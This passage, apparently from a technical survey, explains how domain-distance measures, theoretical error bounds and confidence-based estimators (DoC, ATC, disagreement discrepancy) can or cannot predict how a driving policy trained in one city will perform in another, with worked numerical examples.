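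Sun and Zhang designed the score for a different purpose, to predict whether adding a source dataset will improve a model for the target. They compare the score with e₀, the error of a model trained only on target data. They predict that the source will help if the score is below e₀ plus one standard error, and that it will do harm if the score is above e₀ plus five standard errors.

They tested this rule on hospital records and photographs of animals, but not on driving. The rule predicted a benefit for all 11 source hospitals. One transfer method reduced the error with every hospital, but another increased it with seven of them, so the score alone couldn't be used to predict whether a given method would help. Predictions of harm went untested on the hospital records because the rule never made one. The test on animal photographs included predictions of both benefit and harm, and used a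 version of the score for deep networks that share an encoder. The rule was right for all three sources, one helpful and two harmful, but three sources are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

### Earlier measures for robots and simulated agents

Between 2019 and 2023, several research groups built measures around what a robot or simulated agent encounters while acting. Lian and Zhang (2023), in *A Transferability Metric Using Scene Similarity and Local Map Observation*, studied a wheeled robot that navigates with lidar. To compute their global similarity score, they cut the map of the test scene into small windows. They rotate each window in steps of 10 degrees, slide it over the map of the training scene and record the best correlation. The score is the average of these correlations.

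Unlike the Fréchet distance, this measure is asymmetric. It measures whether each part of the new scene has a counterpart in the training scene, without penalizing features found only in the training scene. That suits a policy trained on varied roads and moved to a simpler place.

If no map of the new scene exists, the robot collects small obstacle maps with its lidar as it drives. Lian and Zhang match these maps against the training map and give more weight to positions the robot visited often in training. They then subtract the score the training scene gets when compared with itself.

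Lian and Zhang tested this local score with 17 separately trained agents in 12 simulated scenes, and with one of the agents in 14 real scenes. As similarity to the training scene fell, the average success rate fell and the results varied more. But one simulated scene had about the same success rate as another that was more similar to the training scene. They suggest that the less similar scene was easier because it was open, while the other had narrow passages. The score doesn't measure how difficult the new scene is.

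Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba (2020) compared dynamics instead, in *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. They trained policies in simulation to turn a block in a robot hand. In the same simulation, they trained a second network to predict how the state would change after each action. They then applied this network to about 500 recorded trajectories of the real hand and computed

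−(1/N) Σ log p(Δsₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here Δsₜ is the change in state after action aₜ in state sₜ, and N is the number of steps. The value is low if the real hand moved as expected from the simulation.

The measure ranked three training schemes in the same order as their results on the real hand. Policies trained with fixed simulator settings averaged 2.5 successful rotations, those trained with settings drawn from hand-picked ranges averaged 5.6, and those trained with automatically widened ranges averaged 25.0. The measure ranked individual policies less reliably. Among five policies trained with the same algorithm, the one with the best (lowest) value, 55.4, achieved 17.3 rotations, while two with nearly equal values, 59.4 and 59.5, achieved 30.7 and 16.5.

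A driving team could train such a model in its simulator and apply it to logs of real steering and braking. If all the logs come from gentle driving on dry roads, a good value would provide no evidence about hard braking in the rain.

Other measures compare two decision processes state by state. Narayan and Leong (2019), in *Effects of Task Similarity on Policy Transfer with Selective Exploration*, count the combinations of state and action whose consequences differ noticeably between source and target. For each combination, they compute the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two probability distributions p and q over the next state:

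√(½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)), with m = (p + q)/2

KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of p log(p/m) over the possible next states. If edging forward at a merge opens a gap 80 per cent of the time in one city and 30 per cent in another, the distance is 0.36 using natural logarithms. With a threshold of 0.3, this combination would add one to the count.

In their navigation experiment, reusing the source policy helped in a task with few such differences but hurt in the task with the most. The count treats all combinations equally, so a change at a busy merge counts as much as one in an empty car park. It also requires a list of discrete states, which camera images don't provide.

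In *An advantage based policy transfer algorithm for reinforcement learning*, Alam, Naghizadeh and Hoelzle (2023) train two networks on source data, one to predict the next state and the other to predict the reward. On target data, the first network's average error measures how much the dynamics differ, and the second's measures how much the goals differ. (The printed algorithm uses the target's own network for this test, but the text uses the source's, which is the version that makes sense.) For simulated walking robots, the dynamics error rose as the team increased joint damping or changed leg length.

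They collected the data by having the robot act at random, which they acknowledge may not reveal the dynamics of a complex task. Random actions would also be dangerous on a public road, so a driving team would have to use ordinary driving logs. The comparison would then cover only the actions that drivers normally take.

### Choosing a source policy by similarity

A company with policies from several cities could use a distance to choose which one to start from in a new place. Capurso, Piccoli and Bacciu (2025) test this idea on simple simulated driving tasks in *FAST*. Their library holds policies for six tasks, including a highway, an intersection and a roundabout. An encoder turns four consecutive frames of each task into features, and a language model does the same for a short description such as "follow the tracks while avoiding collisions". The program joins the two lists of numbers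 and computes the cosine similarity between the new task and each source task:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

At regular intervals during training on the new task, the source policy with the highest similarity takes over driving for a while if its similarity exceeds a threshold. The new policy learns from the resulting data.

On an oval track called Indiana, the program mostly chose the highway and roundabout policies. When the team tested three source policies there without further training, the intersection policy had the highest average reward, 13.64, followed by the roundabout policy with 10.66 and the highway policy with 3.36. The similarity score had therefore favoured the highway policy over the intersection policy, which performed much better.

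The results vary widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 12.70 for the intersection policy. If each average comes from 50 episodes, the intersection policy's lead over the roundabout policy could be chance, but its lead over the highway policy is about five standard errors. Perhaps the encoder represents an oval track as similar to a highway, but the track requires the steering that a policy learns at junctions. None of the three policies came close to completing the task, so the experiment shows a wrong ranking of weak policies.

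A policy that performs poorly without further training might still be a useful teacher, but the results are unclear on this too. With frames alone, the average reward on Indiana after training was 53.82, compared with 55.25 for training from scratch. With frames and text, the program used only the roundabout policy and the average was 107.92, but the standard deviation was 191.83 and the team used a single training seed. On the hardest track, adding text lowered the reward from 220.25 to 196.45. The team had given that track the same description as an easier one, so the text couldn't distinguish them.

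### Encoders, sample sizes and rare scenes

The choice of encoder can change what an analyst finds even if the overall distance stays the same. Lu and colleagues compared encoders with 10, 64 and 128 features, plus a more heavily regularised 64-feature version, on the same road-test data. The domain classifier's accuracy was between about 54 and 56 per cent for all four. But when the team looked for which groups of scenes differed, the less regularised 64-feature encoder produced usable groups, the 10-feature encoder produced scattered fragments that hardly overlapped with them, and the other two produced none.

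Distances from different encoders also have different scales. *HistoFID* (2026), which compares collections of pathology images, divides each Fréchet distance by a floor, the distance the same encoder gives between two equal, non-overlapping halves of a single collection. If Boston and Singapore are 60 apart and two halves of the Boston data are 20 apart, the ratio is 3. In driving data, the halves should come from different drives, and preferably different districts. If neighbouring frames are split between the halves, the floor will be too low and the ratio too high.

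The floor is above zero even for identical domains partly because the Fréchet distance is biased upwards in small samples. Chen and colleagues show that the bias can grow with d²/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of samples. When samples of independent normal features with variance 1 are compared with the known distribution they came from, the bias is roughly d²/(4n). With 2,048 features and 50,000 samples, the estimate would average about 21 although the true distance is 0. They also cite a constructed example, with the same numbers of features and samples, in which the estimates consistently rank distributions in the wrong order.

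Using the same number of samples for every comparison doesn't fully solve this, because the bias also depends on the distributions. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) made this point and recommended squared MMD, which can be estimated without bias.

An analyst who prefers the Fréchet distance can remove most of the bias by extrapolation. The simplest method splits N samples into one third and two thirds, estimates the distance from each part and computes

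2 × D²(2N/3) − D²(N/3)

In the example above, the two parts would give about 31.5 and 63, and 2 × 31.5 − 63 = 0. Chen and colleagues extend this to higher-order corrections. On images from seven generators, one of their estimators with 10,000 samples matched the accuracy of an older extrapolation method with 50,000.

Their theory assumes independent samples, but frames from the same drive are not independent. Using widely spaced frames helps. Resampling whole drives, as with the performance drop, shows how much the distance depends on a few drives.

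Rare scenes barely change the proxy A-distance or the Fréchet distance, however many frames are sampled. Suppose that one Singapore frame in a thousand shows a flooded underpass, that no Boston frame does, and that the cities are otherwise identical. Even the best possible classifier could beat guessing only on the flooded frames, so its accuracy would be 50.05 per cent and the proxy A-distance 0.002. Telling that accuracy from 50 per cent would take nearly four million independent test frames. If the flooded frames lie ten standard deviations from the rest along one feature, they add about 0.0025 to the squared Fréchet distance, the same amount as shifting every frame by a twentieth of a standard deviation, perhaps through slightly duller light.

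Breaking the distance into parts can help with less rare differences. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) divides the total exactly among directions in feature space, so an analyst could check whether most of it comes from vegetation or from road markings. Lu and colleagues instead look for groups of similar scenes. They average the domain classifier's output over each scene's nearest neighbours and flag the neighbourhoods where the average is reliably above or below ½. Comparing two weeks of road tests this way revealed more U-turns, more cut-ins by large vehicles, and temporary roadworks that made the car slow down.

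Three flooded underpasses in a month of recordings are too few to form such a neighbourhood. To find them, the analyst has to list hazardous situations in advance and count how often each occurs in the two datasets.

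## What a distance between domains can and cannot guarantee

A small distance between the Boston and Singapore domains would be much more useful if it limited how badly a policy trained in Boston could drive in Singapore. Researchers have proved several such limits, but each depends on assumptions about the two cities, and with realistic numbers the limit is often too high to rule anything out.

### A bound on single decisions

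Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied predictors that choose between two answers, such as braking or not braking for each camera image. For every predictor in a given family, they proved that

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

An error here is the share of inputs that get the wrong answer. The divergence d is based on the share of images on which two predictors in the family give different answers. It is twice the largest gap between this share in Boston and in Singapore, over all pairs of predictors. Estimating d requires images from both cities but not the correct answers for them. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, Boston plus Singapore, that any single predictor in the family can achieve. It is small only if one predictor can do well in both cities.

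The proof compares the policy h with the predictor h* that achieves λ. In Singapore, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, they disagree in Singapore at most ½d more often than in Boston. In Boston, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their Boston errors. The Singapore error of h is therefore at most its Boston error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors in the two cities.

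Suppose the Boston policy is wrong on 2 per cent of Boston images, and a domain classifier tells the two cities apart with an error of 5 per cent. The proxy A-distance is 2(1 − 2 × 0.05) = 1.8. Using this for d gives a bound of 0.02 + 0.9 + λ, which is at least 0.92. A coin toss would be wrong only half the time, so the bound is too loose to inform any decision.

For the bound to be 0.10 with λ = 0.01, the proxy distance would have to be 0.14, which means a classifier could identify the right city only 53.5 per cent of the time. The distances measured in Lu and colleagues' road tests would add 0.07 to the source error between different weeks in the same region and 0.33 between different regions, so the bound might be useful for moving a policy to another week but not to another region.

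The calculation also uses the proxy distance in place of d, a different quantity. The proxy measures how well a classifier can separate the cities. If that classifier comes from the same family as the policy, the proxy is a lower limit on d, as Ben-David and colleagues point out, but a guarantee needs an upper limit. A classifier from a richer family can make the proxy too high, because it may pick up differences that don't affect the decision to brake. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives an example where linear and nonlinear classifiers produce different divergences for the same adaptation problem.

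The full theorem adds another term because the analyst has only a sample of images. This term alone is about 0.86 for linear predictors with 1,600 features, a million independent images from each city and 95 per cent confidence.

Ben-David and colleagues did not expect the bound to give usable error rates. They tested it on classifiers that separate positive from negative product reviews, with clothing as the target. For books and DVDs as sources, the distance alone was well above ½, the error rate of random guessing, so it gave no useful guarantee. Classifiers trained on more distant product categories did make more errors on clothing reviews, so the distance still helped to rank the sources.

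### Opposite sides of the road

For the product reviews, the team left λ out of the calculation because one classifier that weighs positive and negative words should work for every kind of product. An analyst cannot assume that one policy will work in every driving environment. In the earlier example, every image shows an empty street, and traffic keeps right in the source city and left in the target city. Suppose the images now differ slightly between the cities, so that the best possible classifier names the correct city 51 per cent of the time. The proxy A-distance is then 0.04. If the policy's source error is 2 per cent and the analyst ignores λ, the target error appears to be at most 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04.

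In this example, λ is 0.98. Choosing the correct side of the road is the same task as recognising the city, so the best single predictor for both cities is the best domain classifier. It is wrong 49 per cent of the time on average, so its error rates in the two cities add up to 0.98. The complete bound is 1.02, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. The policy's actual target error is at least 0.96. It chooses the right-hand side for 98 per cent of the source images, and the two cities' images are similar enough that this share can fall by at most 2 points in the target city, where that side is always wrong.

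The bound would be no better if the cities looked different. If the city could be identified from every image, one predictor could be right in both cities and λ would be 0, but ½d would be 1. In this example, ½d and λ always add up to 1 if the family of predictors is rich enough.

Real recordings contain many other scenes. If only 3 per cent of the images in each city showed indistinguishable streets of this kind, and one policy could handle everything else, λ would be 0.03. The bound might then look acceptable even though the errors behind that 0.03 would all be driving on the wrong side of the road, because the theorem gives every error the same weight.

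An encoder can create the same problem where none existed. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the right answer is "yes" above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the right answer is "yes" below 1½. A predictor that answers "yes" between −½ and 1½ is always right in both domains, so λ is 0.

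The encoder then adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs. Both sets are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so any distance between them is 0. But the right answer is "yes" above ½ in the source and below ½ in the target. For each encoded value, every predictor is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so λ rises to 1.

Engineers sometimes train encoders to make two domains indistinguishable, hoping that a policy using the resulting features will work in both. In driving, the encoder might remove the cues that show the car is in Singapore. The same features could then require different actions in Singapore and the training city, even if the same raw image would require the same action in both. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes this possibility in general terms. A small distance between features trained to hide the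 city is therefore no evidence that the policy will work in Singapore.

Removing information about the city from the features also causes errors if the two cities require an action at different rates. Suppose 10 per cent of Boston images and 40 per cent of Singapore images call for braking. If the features have the same distribution in both cities, the policy brakes equally often in both. A policy that is perfect in Boston would brake on 10 per cent of Singapore images and be wrong on at least 30 per cent. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proves a general lower bound on the error from such differences in frequency.

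An analyst can't calculate λ from unlabelled images, because λ depends on the correct actions in the target environment. With recordings of Singapore drivers, the company could train one policy on both cities and use its total error as an upper limit on λ. But, as with the cross-learning score, the company could use the same recordings to test the Boston policy directly.

### Errors that build up during a drive

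The theorem for single decisions treats images as independent, but a driving policy's mistakes change what it sees next. This matters even if the policy stays in Boston. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit that grows with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a drive has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy departs from the expert's action with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. Then

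policy's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

At each step, the policy has a probability of roughly ε of making its first mistake, and in the worst case every later step is also wrong. The number of mistakes can never exceed the number of steps, T, so the bound is useless once T reaches 1/ε. With ten decisions a second and an error rate of 2 per cent, T reaches 1/ε after five seconds.

Costs do grow this fast in some problems, but under one condition they grow only linearly. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, measure ε in the situations the policy itself brings about. If one mistake adds at most u to the cost the expert would have from then on, the policy's extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 5 and ε = 0.02, a one-minute drive of 600 steps has an extra cost of at most 60, whereas T²ε would be 7,200. The bound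 u is small if an expert who took over after any mistake could soon return to normal driving, which is plausible after a 10-centimetre drift but not after a collision.

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) qualify the quadratic result for policies that learn only from recordings. They analyse training with log loss, which penalises a policy by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the expert's action. For a given number of recorded drives, growth with drive length is linear if the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, the policy family can reproduce the expert exactly, and the policy uses the same parameters at every step. This is consistent with the earlier theorem because that theorem assumes a fixed error per step, while the new analysis limits the chance that the trained policy departs from the expert anywhere in the drive.

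Human drivers don't meet the first condition, because the same person may wait behind a van one day and pass it the next. When a policy learns from such drivers, the number of recordings it needs can still grow with the square of the drive's length. The analysis also assumes that training and driving take place in the same environment, so it doesn't cover the move to Singapore.

### When only the images differ

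Liu and Cao (2025), in *State-Conditional Adversarial Learning*, derive a bound for a policy that moves to a place where the camera images change and everything else stays the same. An encoder turns each image into features, and a control head turns the features into steering and throttle. The bound is

target loss ≤ source loss + α √( (2γ/(1 − γ)) × (L + σ) )

The loss is the average difference between the policy's action and the expert's in the situations the policy reaches, and α is its largest possible value. The discount factor γ sets how much later steps count, and γ = 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of roughly 100 steps. L compares the source and target features for the same vehicle state, such as the same distance from the centre line on the same bend. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of features, averaged over the states the policy visits in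 the source. Because the states are matched, L doesn't increase merely because one dataset contains more bends. σ is the corresponding divergence between the distributions of images.

The proof follows the drive forward from a common starting point. A difference in features can change the action, which changes the next state. The factor γ/(1 − γ) sums these effects over later steps.

The bound is worthless if the source and target never produce the same image, because σ is then infinite. However, the loss depends on an image only through its features, so the same proof works with features in place of images. This removes σ and leaves an added term of α√(2L/(1 − γ)). Even then, the features have to match almost perfectly. With γ = 0.99, the added term is below a tenth of α only if L is below 0.00005. For a single normally distributed feature with the same spread in both domains, that allows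 a shift of less than one hundredth of a standard deviation.

The bound assumes that the starting states and dynamics are the same in both places, and that the expert acts the same way in both. The two cities that drive on opposite sides of the road violate the last assumption. The policy's features could still match perfectly between them, making L equal to 0. The target loss would then equal the source loss, but only because the theorem compares the policy with an expert who keeps right in both cities.

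Liu and Cao tested the idea on simulated racing cars in CARLA, using one track shape with very different surroundings. They trained 20 agents, each in its own source domain, until they imitated the expert almost perfectly there. They ran all the agents in a target domain without further training. The estimated L correlated strongly with how closely the agents imitated the expert in the target domain and how far they drove. This supports using L to rank policies, at least when only the appearance of the track changes.

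They also trained agents to reduce L, using between 128 and 2,048 target images with known vehicle states but no expert actions. These agents drove about as far as agents trained in the target with an expert's help, and sometimes farther. The comparison used the longest distance an agent drove in each trial, which may be much better than its usual performance. In another test, the target images came from a slow, cautious controller while the agent learned to race. The vehicle state in these experiments included heading, position across the track and the curvature ahead, but not other road users, so the results provide little evidence about city traffic.

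### When actions have different consequences

The simulation lemma covers dynamics shift. It compares the total discounted reward that one policy earns in two environments with the same rewards. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between their next-state distributions, over all states and actions, and R the largest reward for a single step. Then

difference in total reward ≤ γδR/(1 − γ)²

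At each step, at most a fraction δ of the probability moves to different next states. Each such change can reduce the return by at most the whole future reward, R/(1 − γ), and the changes accumulate over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this is too pessimistic when the environments differ a lot. The usual proof allows another share δ to go astray at every step, even after the shares add up to more than the whole probability. They instead track how much of the two state distributions still overlaps. After t steps, the overlap is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ, which leads to the limit

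R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

The table compares the two limits for γ = 0.99 and R = 1. The total reward can't exceed 100.

| δ | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

The limit on how much reward the policy can lose cannot be lowered without further assumptions. Lobel and Parr prove this with two environments. In one, the policy earns the full reward forever. In the other, it has a probability δ at each step of entering a state with no reward, which it can never leave. In driving, this state would correspond to a serious crash. With ten steps a second and δ = 0.01, the car would crash after ten seconds on average, so losing half the reward is unsurprising.

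Total variation is a poor measure of small differences in vehicle motion. If both environments are deterministic and the car travels a millimetre farther in one, the next states never coincide and δ is 1. Total variation works better for differences in how other drivers respond. In the earlier merging example, the total variation distance between the two cities is 0.5.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses a version of the simulation lemma that replaces the largest distance with an average over the states and actions the policy visits. If merging accounts for 1 per cent of steps and everything else is identical, the average is 0.005, and the lemma allows a loss of up to 49.5 out of 100. To calculate this average, the company would need records of actions and their consequences in Singapore.

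### Assumptions a company can check

The bounds rest on different assumptions, and unlabelled recordings from the target are not enough to confirm any of those in the table.

| Assumption | Where it is used | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| One predictor can do well in both cities | Ben-David and colleagues | Correct actions from Singapore |
| The measured distance is at least as large as d | Ben-David and colleagues | No practical test, since an ordinary domain classifier gives only a lower limit |
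| The expert acts the same way in the same state | Liu and Cao | Traffic rules and recordings of local drivers, for the situations they cover |
| The same action has the same consequences | Liu and Cao | Driving records from Singapore at the relevant speeds and levels of grip |
| An expert could soon recover from any mistake | Ross and colleagues, for linear growth with small u | Closed-loop tests, for the mistakes that occur in them |

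If the right action for every input is the same in both cities, the policy's error on single decisions in the target city can exceed its source error by at most the total variation distance between the two input distributions. This guarantee doesn't need λ. Traffic rules and local recordings can reveal inputs where the right action differs, but they can't show that there are none. Ben-David and colleagues also note that nobody can estimate this distance accurately from a finite sample without restricting the kinds of distribution involved.

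Even a known total variation distance of 0.001 would be far too large to support a claim of fewer than one injury crash in ten million kilometres. At 50 km/h and ten decisions a second, driving ten million kilometres involves 7.2 billion decisions. The guarantee would allow 7.2 million more wrong decisions than the source error alone implies, and any of them could cause a crash.

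## Predicting the target score before driving there

A company that can't guarantee how well its Boston policy will perform in Singapore can still try to estimate it. This predicted target score usually comes from unlabelled Singapore recordings, sometimes with records of what local drivers did. The estimate may be too high or too low, so the company also needs to know how large the errors in such estimates tend to be.

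### Fitting a line through known domains

The most direct method uses places where the company already knows the policy's score. For each one, an analyst measures its distance from Boston and the number of points the policy loses there, and then fits

predicted loss = a + b × distance

Suppose four known domains are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the policy loses 3, 8, 7 and 14 points in them. The best-fitting line has a = 0 and b = 3.2. If Singapore is at distance 5, the predicted loss is 16 points. The line misses the four known losses by 1.4 points on average, but the analyst fitted it to those same losses.

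A fairer test is to leave out one domain at a time, fit the line to the other three, and predict the loss in the one left out. Without the most distant domain, the line predicts a loss of 10 points there instead of 14. The average error over all four domains is 2.7 points. Singapore is farther away than any known domain, which adds uncertainty. Even if the relationship is a straight line, the usual 95 per cent prediction interval for Singapore runs from about 0 to 32 points.

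Many teams would have even fewer domains. The nuPlan recordings cover four cities, so with Boston as the source and Singapore as the target, only Las Vegas and Pittsburgh remain. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the fit is no evidence of the line's accuracy. A team could create more domains by dividing its recordings by district, weather or time of day. But rain in Pittsburgh and rain in Boston are similar, so the team should leave out both together when testing the line's predictions.

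For this reason, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) grouped similar shifts when they tested the method on image classifiers in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*. They used 12 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fitted each line on artificially altered images, such as blurred ones, and then predicted accuracy on two kinds of new data.

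On other artificial alterations, the line based on Fréchet distance was off by 3.9 points on average. The distances were much less reliable on natural shifts, which included sketches and video frames. There, the line based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) was off by 10 points, and two measures based on domain classifiers did little better than assuming no loss of accuracy, which was off by 23. None of the distances, including Fréchet, beat using the classifier's average confidence as the estimate of its accuracy, which was off by 9.2 points. A company that fits its line on Boston images with added fog and blur, then applies it to Singapore, would also be extrapolating from artificial to natural shifts.

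### Using the policy's own confidence

Guillory and colleagues got better results from the change in the classifier's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its chosen answer. Their difference of confidences (DoC) is

DoC = average confidence on source data − average confidence on target data

In the simplest version, the predicted target accuracy is the source accuracy minus DoC. Suppose a policy chooses among a few manoeuvres and is right on 90 per cent of Boston frames. If its average confidence is 96 per cent in Boston and 84 per cent in Singapore, DoC is 12 points and the predicted accuracy is 78 per cent. Average confidence alone would give 84 per cent, because it does not correct for the policy's overconfidence in Boston.

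On the natural shifts, this version's predictions were off by 7.2 points on average. Fitting a line from DoC to lost accuracy reduced the average error to 5.0 points. However, the fitted version was off by 38.9 points on a collection of photographs chosen to make ImageNet classifiers fail.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a related method called Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC). With the same policy, it works as follows:

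1. Run the policy on 1,000 labelled Boston frames kept out of training. It chooses the right manoeuvre on 900 of them, so its error is 10 per cent.
2. Sort these frames by confidence and set a threshold with 10 per cent of them, or 100 frames, below it. Suppose the threshold is 0.62.
3. Run the policy on 10,000 unlabelled Singapore frames. If its confidence is below 0.62 on 2,500 of them, or 25 per cent, the predicted accuracy is 75 per cent.

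The 100 Boston frames below the threshold don't have to be the 100 that the policy got wrong. If "confident" means above the threshold and "hesitant" means below it, then in any domain

predicted accuracy − true accuracy = share confident but wrong − share hesitant but right

The choice of threshold makes these two shares equal in Boston, but nothing ensures that they stay equal in Singapore.

ATC overestimates accuracy when a policy is confidently wrong. Suppose 3,000 of the 7,500 confident Singapore frames show streets without markings, and the policy puts 98 per cent of its probability on the right-hand half of the road in each. If it is correct on all the other confident frames and wrong on all the hesitant ones, its true accuracy is 45 per cent, but ATC still predicts 75 per cent. If every frame showed such a street, ATC would predict 100 per cent accuracy for a policy that was always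 wrong. DoC has the same weakness, because the policy's confidence doesn't fall.

In experiments on images and text, Garg and colleagues report that ATC's predictions missed by an average of 0.4 to 5.8 points on most datasets. The method did worse when the test data contained new subtypes of a category the classifier had learned. In four such tests with one network, the average miss was 6.6 to 18.3 points with new subtypes, compared with 4.2 to 10.3 with familiar ones. A driving policy that learned to recognize buses in Boston would face a similar change in Singapore.

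They also fitted a DoC line on shifts with familiar subtypes and applied it to shifts with new subtypes. On one dataset, the line reduced the average prediction error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's average error was only 10.2 points without a fitted line.

### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that these failures are unavoidable without assumptions about the shift. Suppose an analyst knows the source distribution p_S(x, y) and the target input distribution p_T(x). The analyst can determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if this information and the assumptions about the shift allow exactly one p_T(y | x), the distribution of labels given each target input.

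If two sets of right answers were possible, a classifier could follow one of them on the inputs where they differ. Its accuracy would then depend on which set was real, and the analyst couldn't tell. So anyone who could determine the accuracy of every classifier would know the right answers and could use them to build the best possible classifier. In this sense, identifying the target accuracy is as hard as identifying the best possible classifier.

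Two assumptions can give different answers from the same recordings. Suppose a policy's only input is whether someone is standing near the kerb, and it brakes whenever someone is. In Boston, 10 per cent of frames call for braking. Someone is near the kerb in 90 per cent of those frames and in 10 per cent of the others, so the policy brakes on 18 per cent of frames and is right on 90 per cent of all frames.

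In Singapore, someone is near the kerb in half the frames. If this is covariate shift, people there stand near the kerb more often but are as likely to step out as people in Boston. Half of the policy's braking would then be needless, and its accuracy would be about 74 per cent. Under label shift, the right actions change in frequency while the inputs that go with each action stay the same. Braking would then be right in half of all frames, and the policy's accuracy would still be 90 per cent. Unlabelled recordings can't show which shift has occurred.

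The same problem applies to continuous outputs such as paths. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), which covers classification and regression, concludes that it isn't feasible to predict target labels meaningfully without assumptions about the shift.

### A bound from the strongest plausible objection

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, make their assumption explicit and derive an upper limit on the error. They train a second classifier, called the critic, to agree with the policy on source data and disagree with it on target data. The critic represents an alternative version of the right answers, which fits the policy's behaviour in Boston but implies that the policy is often wrong in Singapore. The disagreement discrepancy is

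Δ = disagreement on target data − disagreement on source data

If the true answers produce no larger discrepancy than the critic does, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

target error ≤ source error + Δ + √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T))

Here n_S and n_T are the numbers of held-out source and target samples, and the source error and Δ are measured on those samples. Suppose the policy's source error is 10 per cent, and the critic disagrees with it on 2 per cent of Boston frames and 30 per cent of Singapore frames. With 10,000 independent frames from each city and δ = 0.01, the last term is 3.4 points. The error limit is 10 + 28 + 3.4, or 41.4 per cent, so the policy should be right at least 58.6 per cent of the time.

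This limit is often tighter than Ben-David and colleagues' because it concerns one trained policy rather than every pair of predictors in a family. Rosenfeld and Garg also restrict the critic to linear functions of the policy's features or output scores. They argue that the true answers are unlikely to be the worst possible ones for a particular policy.

On the image datasets, the limit based on output scores held in 99 per cent of cases when the encoder had not been trained to make domains indistinguishable. ATC avoided overestimating accuracy in only 30 per cent of those cases. However, the limit was further from the true error, by 15.0 points on average compared with 6.7 for ATC. When the encoder had been trained to make domains indistinguishable, the limit held in only 75 per cent of cases, because such training makes it harder for a critic to treat the domains differently.

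The nearly identical empty streets from the earlier example violate the assumption. No critic can achieve a discrepancy above 2 points there, so with unlimited data the supposed limit is still 4 per cent, even though the policy is almost always wrong. If the features clearly distinguished the cities, a critic could choose the left in Singapore and the right in Boston, and the limit would correctly allow for the policy always being wrong.

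### From a choice of answers to a planned path

A planned path is rarely simply right or wrong, so these methods must be adapted for driving. One option is to define failure, for example as leaving the drivable area within four seconds, and predict how often it happens. ATC then needs a score that ranks scenes by how likely the policy is to fail. For a policy that outputs a single path, the analyst could train several copies and measure how far apart their paths are. This ranking can be poor because the copies may also differ where several plans are safe, such as behind a stopped van.

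Difference of confidences (DoC) is harder to adapt to driving because it uses a drop in confidence to estimate the drop in accuracy. A driving policy may output a probability density over positions, but the value of a density depends on the unit of length (0.5 per metre is 0.005 per centimetre), and it isn't the probability that the plan is safe. The analyst would need to fit a line that converts changes in density into changes in performance.

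For the disagreement discrepancy, the analyst could count two paths as disagreeing if they end more than two metres apart. The analyst could also use the distance itself, but would have to cap it. Otherwise, a critic could make the discrepancy arbitrarily large by outputting absurd paths.

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tested a method much like ATC on two policies that control a robot arm. Each policy succeeded in about 65 per cent of its attempts to grasp objects under normal conditions. For each starting image, the team measured how far the policy's internal features were from those of the most similar training images. They set a threshold that put about 35 per cent of normal images above it, to match the failure rate. For each of 12 changes, such as coloured light or a higher table, they edited 100 images to show the change and predicted

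success rate = 1 − share of images above the threshold

In more than 500 real attempts, the predictions missed by an average of 10 points for one policy and 19 for the other. The team compares these errors with the sampling noise from testing each condition only about 20 times, which alone would produce an average miss of roughly 10 points at most. That noise could account for the first policy's error but only about half of the second's.

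The method also can't detect changes that don't appear in the images, such as low grip on a road that looks dry. One starting image may help a lot in predicting how a short grasp will go, but much less in predicting how a 20-minute drive through city traffic will go.

The other option is to predict the average loss, such as the distance between the planned path and the one a good driver took. Under covariate shift, the analyst can reweight the losses from the source domain:

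target loss = average over source frames of w(x) × loss(x), with w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

Suppose 5 per cent of Boston frames and 40 per cent of Singapore frames show wet roads, and that this is the only difference. If the average loss is 1.2 metres on wet roads and 0.4 on dry ones, it is 0.44 metres in Boston and should be 0.72 in Singapore. Each wet Boston frame gets a weight of 8, so the estimate depends heavily on a few frames. By the usual formula, 10,000 weighted frames carry about as much information as 2,800 unweighted ones. If a situation occurs in Singapore but in no Boston frame, reweighting cannot account for it.

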